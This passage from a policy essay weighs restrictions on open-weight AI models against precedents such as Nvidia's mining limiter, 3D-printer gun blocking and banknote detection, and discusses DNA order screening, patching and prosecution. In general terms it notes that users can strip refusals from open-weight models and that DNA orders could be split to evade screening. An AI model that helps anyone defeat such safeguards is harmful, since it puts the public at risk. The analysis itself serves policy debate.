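Ethereum mining was a good target for Nvidia's limiter because it repeatedly read from a table of several gigabytes in an unusual pattern that few games would resemble. The chip, its firmware and Nvidia's driver software checked one another to protect the limiter. But within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit on some cards. By August 2021, mining software could bring limited cards to about 70% of their normal mining speed, and by May 2022 to full speed. Ethereum stopped using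 mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

The limiter did not harm people who only played games. Some who also mined overnight lost income for a while, and others mined different currencies. It is unclear whether the limiter helped gamers much, because cards remained scarce and expensive through most of 2021.

### 3D printers and guns

The newest attempt targets 3D printers, which build objects from thin layers of plastic or other material. New York was the first state to require them to block gun designs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the requirement on 27 May 2026 as part of a budget bill, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* (2026) reports that the law also makes it a crime to distribute blueprints for illegal printed guns. Printer makers don't have to do anything yet because a state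 working group must first recommend standards. The blocking requirement would begin in 2029, or later if the group finds that the technology isn't ready, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026).

California followed on 26 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 2047. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) explains that the law's main requirement, a ban on selling printers without blocking technology, may never take effect. From July 2027 the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM International, a private standards body, has published a standard for the technology. The department can stop checking if ASTM has published nothing by July 2029. If ASTM does publish a standard and it shows that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to write rules,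 and the ban starts a year later. If ASTM published just before the deadline and the department used all its time, the ban would begin around mid-2032.

Legislators cut a lot from the bill before it passed. Earlier versions set penalties of up to $25,000, required manufacturers to certify each model, and made it a crime to disable the blocker in order to make guns. The summary of the final bill in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) no longer mentions that crime. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that printers people already own are exempt. But legislators also removed an exemption for machines sold only to aerospace, medical and engineering firms, so some industrial printers may now come under the law. The only remaining exemption for a particular trade covers printers used solely to make film and television props.

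#### What a printer can recognise

The proposed software would compare each design with a library of gun parts and block any design that was too similar to one of them. Everytown for Gun Safety, the bill's sponsor, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) that this technology already exists.

EFF's *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026) explains that a typical 3D printer receives only a long list of movements, such as going from one point to another while squeezing out plastic. One simple rectangular part took 173,490 lines. EFF says the small computers inside many printers couldn't turn those lines back into a shape and compare it with a library of designs. The printer would have to send every job to the manufacturer's servers, which would expose people's designs, or accept jobs only from approved software on the owner's computer. Requiring approved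 software would tie people to one company's product, which might stop working if the company closed.

EFF also expects people to evade the comparison by slightly altering designs, which they could then share with people who lack the skill to make the changes themselves. The comparison would also flag toys and props that look like guns. A stricter filter would catch more altered guns but block more toys. The June version of California's bill allowed for some missed guns by barring the state from requiring a perfect detection rate.

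Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote in *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026) that he understood the goal of New York's bill but that it faced the same problem as copy protection, citing Doctorow. Michael Weinberg, a board member of the Open Source Hardware Association, objected in 3D Printing Industry that hobbyists were already making guns at home with computer-controlled cutting machines. Most homemade guns may not come from printers. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (*New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company*, 2026) that guns built from mail-order kits are far more common in California than printed ones.

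California's laws have also grown much as Doctorow predicted. After restricting unlicensed gunmaking, the state allowed lawsuits against people who share gun-printing files, and then turned to the printers. In October, San Diego County sued a company that makes plastic for the printers. Doctorow would say that each rule failed and led to the next, but the problem was also growing. Police across the United States sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, although nobody knows how many of those were printed.

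### Why banknote detection lasted

| Case | What the measure had to recognise or control | Suppliers | Could it tolerate evasion? | Ordinary owners' reason to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | Any encrypted call | One, with many rivals | Hardly, if serious criminals avoided it | Privacy from the government |
| Encryption exports | Any strong encryption | Many, some of them abroad | Hardly | Better security |
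| Copy protection | Any copy of a work | Many | Only until someone shared an unlocked copy | Free films, backups and repairs |
| Banknote detection | A fixed printed pattern | Fairly few | Yes | Almost none |
| Mining limiter | One calculation | One | Yes | Daily income |
| 3D-printer blocking | Many changeable shapes | Many | Partly | Privacy, repairs and freedom from false alarms |

A restriction can fail even when there are few suppliers and a recognisable target. Nvidia's mining limiter had both advantages, and it could have let a few miners through, since Nvidia only wanted to leave more cards for gamers. But the limiter cost many owners money every day, and they needed only one group of programmers to write software that removed it. There is much less demand for ways around the restrictions on copying banknotes, because hardly anyone would buy a better banknote copier.

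Central banks also have the advantage of designing both the banknote and the mark that the copier looks for. A forger who leaves out the rings gets past the copier but produces a worse forgery. By contrast, a gun part may still work after someone changes its outline, and a DVD plays just as well after someone unlocks it. The best target for a detector is therefore something people can't disguise without making it less useful for their own purpose.

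Six cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and the printer rules haven't taken effect yet. Even so, Doctorow's first claim looks too broad. A general-purpose machine can block one narrow use fairly well if hardly any owners want that use and the authorities can tolerate some failures.

### AI chips and models

Location checks on AI chips come closest to the banknote case. The chips have few suppliers, and a chip's secret key is a much better basis for a check than a program that anyone can rewrite. An ordinary data centre in Malaysia loses little by proving that its chips are still there. Some evasion is also tolerable, because a hundred smuggled chips won't train a leading model. But people will try harder to defeat these checks than the ones in copiers, because smugglers can make millions of dollars from one shipment.

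A chip designed to block dangerous models would be closer to Nvidia's limiter, but its task would be harder. Mining Ethereum uses a chip differently from playing a game, whereas running a dangerous model uses it in much the same way as running a harmless one, and the owner can disguise the model without making it less useful. People with innocent reasons to run altered models would also want to defeat the check.

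Refusals in an open-weight model have the same weakness as copy protection on a film disc, since the user gets the locked ability along with everything needed to unlock it. Developers can try to avoid this problem by filtering the training data to leave out abilities most users don't need, such as advanced virology. Film companies can't do the same because customers are paying to see the film on the disc.

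Export controls on model weights share a weakness with export controls on encryption, because foreign developers can publish their own models or encryption software. But a small group could write strong encryption from a textbook, while few companies can afford to train a leading model. Governments therefore have far fewer developers to deal with before a model is released.

A single failure of an AI restriction can cause far more harm than a single failure of a filter against copying banknotes. Suppose a filter stops 990 of 1,000 attempts. If the other ten each produce a forged $100 note, the loss is $1,000, which a central bank can tolerate. If even one of the ten helps somebody start a pandemic, the filter has failed to prevent the most serious harm, although stopping the other 990 was still worth a great deal. The harm from cyber attacks falls between forgery and a pandemic. Companies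 already survive some ransomware, but an attack on a power grid could be much worse.

The calculation also depends on the attempts being independent. With copiers they are, because a forger who gets past the detector in one machine leaves the detectors in all the others working. But once somebody publishes an unlocked model, the 990 people the filter stopped can download it. For a published model, a filter that stops 99% of attempts may therefore only delay them until the first success.

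## Who bears the cost of control, and what could be done instead?

A restriction on open-weight models would have drawbacks even if nobody evaded it. People who now run a model on their own computer, most of whom would never attack anyone, would have to use an online service instead. They would lose some privacy and control, and many would pay more.

### Records on someone else's computer

In January 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations suing it over copyright. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* explains that OpenAI could produce the conversations because they were on its servers. If people run a model on their own machines, no company has a collection of their conversations that a court could order it to hand over.

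Non-specialists can now use local models too. Laptops due on sale in autumn 2026, with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, can run models with about 120 billion weights. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues that a business using a closed model gives up both money and the knowledge it reveals through its prompts and corrections.

Moving everyone onto a few services would also create new points of attack, where one break-in could expose the records of thousands of companies. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a car or a rescue drone may not be able to wait even tens of milliseconds for a distant server.

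The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that open weights are attractive mainly because they are the only kind of AI that users can own, rather than use under a company's rules. It accepts that the same freedom makes it impossible to stop criminals from using them.

How much privacy people lose depends on the rule. Testing a model before release requires nothing from its users, but a chip that checks every model has to examine whatever its owner loads.

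### Who decides what may run

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that open models currently threaten security less than government restrictions on them would threaten innovation and liberty. It also sees open models as protection against possible government interference with access to information. The June 2026 order to Anthropic supports this point, since officials could not have switched off a model running on people's own machines.

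Whoever keeps a list of permitted models could also use it for purposes unrelated to safety. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research warning that governments could use effective chip controls to shut down computing they found inconvenient or to favour certain companies. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, still supports such controls if they come with safeguards. Several parties would have to sign any order to slow or disable chips, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person's authorisation. Independent auditors could inspect a log of every order, and the rules would expire unless renewed.

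An expiry date may be the most useful safeguard, because supporters of a rule would have to justify it again every few years. Without one, opponents would normally have to get the rule repealed.

Cato's objection is strongest against rules that single out open models. The same test of dangerous abilities could apply to open and closed models, but it would still block open releases more often, because the developer of a closed model can respond to a bad result by adding filters and monitoring its customers. Cato's case for having a variety of models doesn't settle what to do about an open model that fails the test.

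### Prices and competitors

*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a November 2026 congressional report that found American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. At that ratio, a start-up that spends $5,000 a month on a Chinese model would pay $150,000 for the same number of tokens from an American one. The real difference is probably smaller, since a better model may need fewer tokens or fewer attempts to finish a job.

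Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that banning open models would mainly protect a few American companies from competition. Brookings similarly worries that a handful of closed providers could become powerful enough to shape regulation in their own favour.

Stout points out that the US government's complaint against Moonshot concerns fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, not open weights. Stout would make the company that runs a model responsible for stopping distillation, because it can see payments and usage patterns long before a regulator can. Anthropic says three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so each account might have looked like an ordinary customer, and Anthropic would have had to notice the links between them.

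Better policing of accounts could slow the copying of closed models, but it wouldn't affect weights that are already public. Once weights are public, Stout argues, defensive tools have to be as widely available as offensive ones, and a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices. This is a good argument for small open models that can spot a fraudulent email or read a security log, but a much weaker one for publishing the most capable model available.

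### Antitrust protection in exchange for open models

American AI companies want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes requiring companies that claim the exemption to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

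The think tank wants to give developers an alternative to Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. Developers could plan around regular American releases. Many hosts could offer each model, and competition between them would push its price towards the cost of the computing it uses.

The proposal offers something to both sides of the dispute, but the models would have to be good enough to replace Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. The Manhattan Institute admits that the range of capability that meets both requirements is narrow. In cybersecurity, it may not exist. GLM-5.3 can already turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, and an American model that programmers preferred to it could probably do so too. An evaluator might approve such a model if they considered only marginal risk,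 but reject it if they applied a fixed limit.

The exemption could also harm competition. Companies that meet to discuss stolen models could agree on prices or release dates at the same meeting, so Congress would have to define narrowly what they may discuss. A company that didn't want the exemption would not have to publish anything.

### The case for waiting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recognises that open weights help research and innovation, particularly for people with few resources, but it also stresses that a release is irreversible. The report leaves open how to balance the two. Supporters of restraint put most weight on irreversibility, because a developer who waits can still publish later. In simplified form, waiting is worthwhile if

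p × s × H > C.

Here p is the chance that the wait reveals a danger the developer can then avoid, H is the harm the danger would have caused, and s is the share of that harm that other models would not have caused anyway. C is the loss caused by the delay, including research that people couldn't do.

Suppose a six-month delay costs $1 billion and the feared pandemic would cost $10 trillion. If 90% of the expected harm would have happened anyway, s is 0.1, and the delay is worthwhile if p is more than 1 in 1,000.

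Nobody knows the true figures, and much of the dispute is about them. People who favour open release tend to think s is close to zero, because another developer will soon publish something similar. Supporters of restraint think H is so large that even a small s matters. The formula can't justify waiting forever, though, because each further delay has its own drawbacks and must have a reasonable chance of revealing something new.

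### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a small group, then widens access as evidence accumulates. Testers then have time to find dangers while the developer can still stop the rollout. The Centre for Future Generations, which wants access to depend on demonstrated safety, argues that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence that open models are safe. That claim seems too strong for old models, which people have had years to misuse, but it is a fair warning about much more capable ones.

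OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. It reported no strong evidence of misuse by the end, but the model was weak by today's standards and might have done little harm anyway. Staged release by one developer also delays access only until a competitor publishes a comparable model. Two young researchers published their own model, the same size as the largest GPT-2, about three months before OpenAI released that version.

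A government can apply the stages to every developer in its country. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect China to allow the free release of basic models, review the security of leading ones and keep the most sensitive for domestic use. This would solve the problem of the least cautious Chinese developer, but Beijing would choose the criteria, and foreign users would have no say in them.

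### Countries that depend on open models

Most countries can't train a leading model. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions (clusters of data centres) in only 39 countries, and 30 of those countries offered graphics processors. The United States and China had 49 of the regions with these processors, and the rest of the world had 52. A government without graphics processors can send its citizens' data to a foreign company, or download a smaller open model and run it on ordinary servers.

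Gomes argues that restricting open models would increase this dependence and push people towards informally shared copies or providers outside Western rules, where there is less oversight. Gomes cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but they do not measure what would happen if a government restricted weights.

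The argument works better for closed models. A customer who left Anthropic's service after the June order and downloaded GLM-5.2 moved from a supervised model to an unsupervised one. But someone who runs an open model at home is already unsupervised, and a restriction might move them to a closed service that monitors for abuse. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but thinks the benefit may disappear unless people have a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud.

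Other suppliers quickly used the June order in their marketing. An article on Lawfare, a legal site, reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised one free of "the risk of export controls". None of them could have built a model in a day or two, so the order affected their marketing more than their development work.

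#### The next release

A country that downloads an open-weight model is less independent than it may seem. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that countries come to depend on the next release, not on the weights they already have. They also need chips, cloud services and trained engineers, which Chinese companies are keen to supply. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

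Sharma compares this with telecoms equipment, which China financed cheaply in many countries. The United States first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from its rural networks, and the approved costs later reached $4.98 billion. For now, replacing a model is much easier than replacing a radio mast. Some Southeast Asian developers build on both American and Chinese models so that they can switch.

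China's draft export controls of October 2026 show how a supplier could use this dependence. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an analysis by the American security think tank CNAS (2026), calls them a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the draft would restrict models trained on "important data" if they had at least 2 trillion weights or ranked among the world's top ten. It would not cover open-source technology that is already public, and some new open-source exports could get automatic licences.

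The final rules may be looser, but the ministry is already collecting information. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that foreign customers could still use the restricted models through websites and apps. An Indian company could therefore keep using the newest Chinese models but lose the ability to run them itself, which was the source of its independence. It could keep the versions it had already downloaded, though these would gradually fall behind.

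### Screening DNA orders

Some measures against misuse don't restrict AI models. A person who wants to build a virus needs materials as well as instructions, and the 2025 trial with novices did not test whether participants could obtain the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders whether the instructions came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

A DNA supplier that screens its orders compares each one with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, the supplier investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack describes this process from inside the industry in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and sometimes means turning down a sale, so a supplier that skips it can win business from one that doesn't.

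On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy on buying synthetic DNA, and it will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. NIST will test the screening software by trying to get dangerous orders past it. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

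It is too early to know how well the new US rules on synthetic DNA will work. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects them to make misuse harder, but worries that someone could split an order into short pieces and spread them among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that DNA can be altered in other ways. Gammack warns that AI can design sequences unlike those in the databases, so the software will have to detect what a sequence does as well as what it resembles.

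The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover private buyers. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would close this gap by requiring suppliers to screen orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). American law can't bind a foreign supplier with no American customers, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks many foreign companies would adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

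The policy does restrict one kind of machine, the benchtop synthesiser, which makes DNA inside a laboratory. New synthesisers must block any job that approved software hasn't cleared. This resembles the blocking rule for 3D printers, but a synthesiser has far fewer owners and a much narrower purpose, and it receives the actual sequence it will make. Machines already in laboratories are exempt, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back.

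### Repairing software sooner

The equivalent measure for cyber attacks is to fix flaws before attackers use them. AI can help find them. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* notes that Mythos found hundreds of flaws in Firefox, as well as flaws in the operating system OpenBSD and the video program FFmpeg that had gone unnoticed for decades. The US defence research agency DARPA has also published the automated repair systems from its AI Cyber Challenge for anyone to use.

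Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Suppose a software company publishes a fix and sends it to users 14 days later, and a hospital installs it 90 days after publication. If an attacker can turn the published fix into an attack within a day, the hospital is exposed for 89 days. If the company sent the fix immediately but the hospital still took 76 days to install it, the hospital would be exposed for 75 days. Paying for staff and equipment to install updates quickly might therefore protect the hospital more than paying for another model that finds flaws.

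Early access, such as Anthropic's offer of Mythos to selected organisations, can give defenders a few months' head start on this work. R Street questions whether limiting access controls a capability or only determines who gets it easily. The selected defenders would benefit in either case, but the hospital probably isn't among them and depends on its software suppliers to find the flaws.

### Prosecuting attackers

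Governments can also punish attacks instead of restricting models. This puts no burden on people who use AI lawfully, and existing laws already cover hacking, fraud and murder. But *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points out that attacks are hard to trace to a particular open-weight model, because the user can switch off identifying marks and keep no records.

Identifying the model used in an attack matters more to a victim who wants to sue the model's developer than to prosecutors, who have to identify the attacker. In a ransomware case, investigators can follow the payments, because the gang still has to collect its money.

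Prosecution works best against people who fear prison and live where the police can reach them. It does little to deter a gang protected by a hostile government, or someone who expects to die in the attack. There is little evidence yet on whether the threat of prosecution reduces AI-assisted crime. Arresting ransomware attackers after their first attack can still protect the next victim, but an arrest after someone has released a pandemic virus comes too late.
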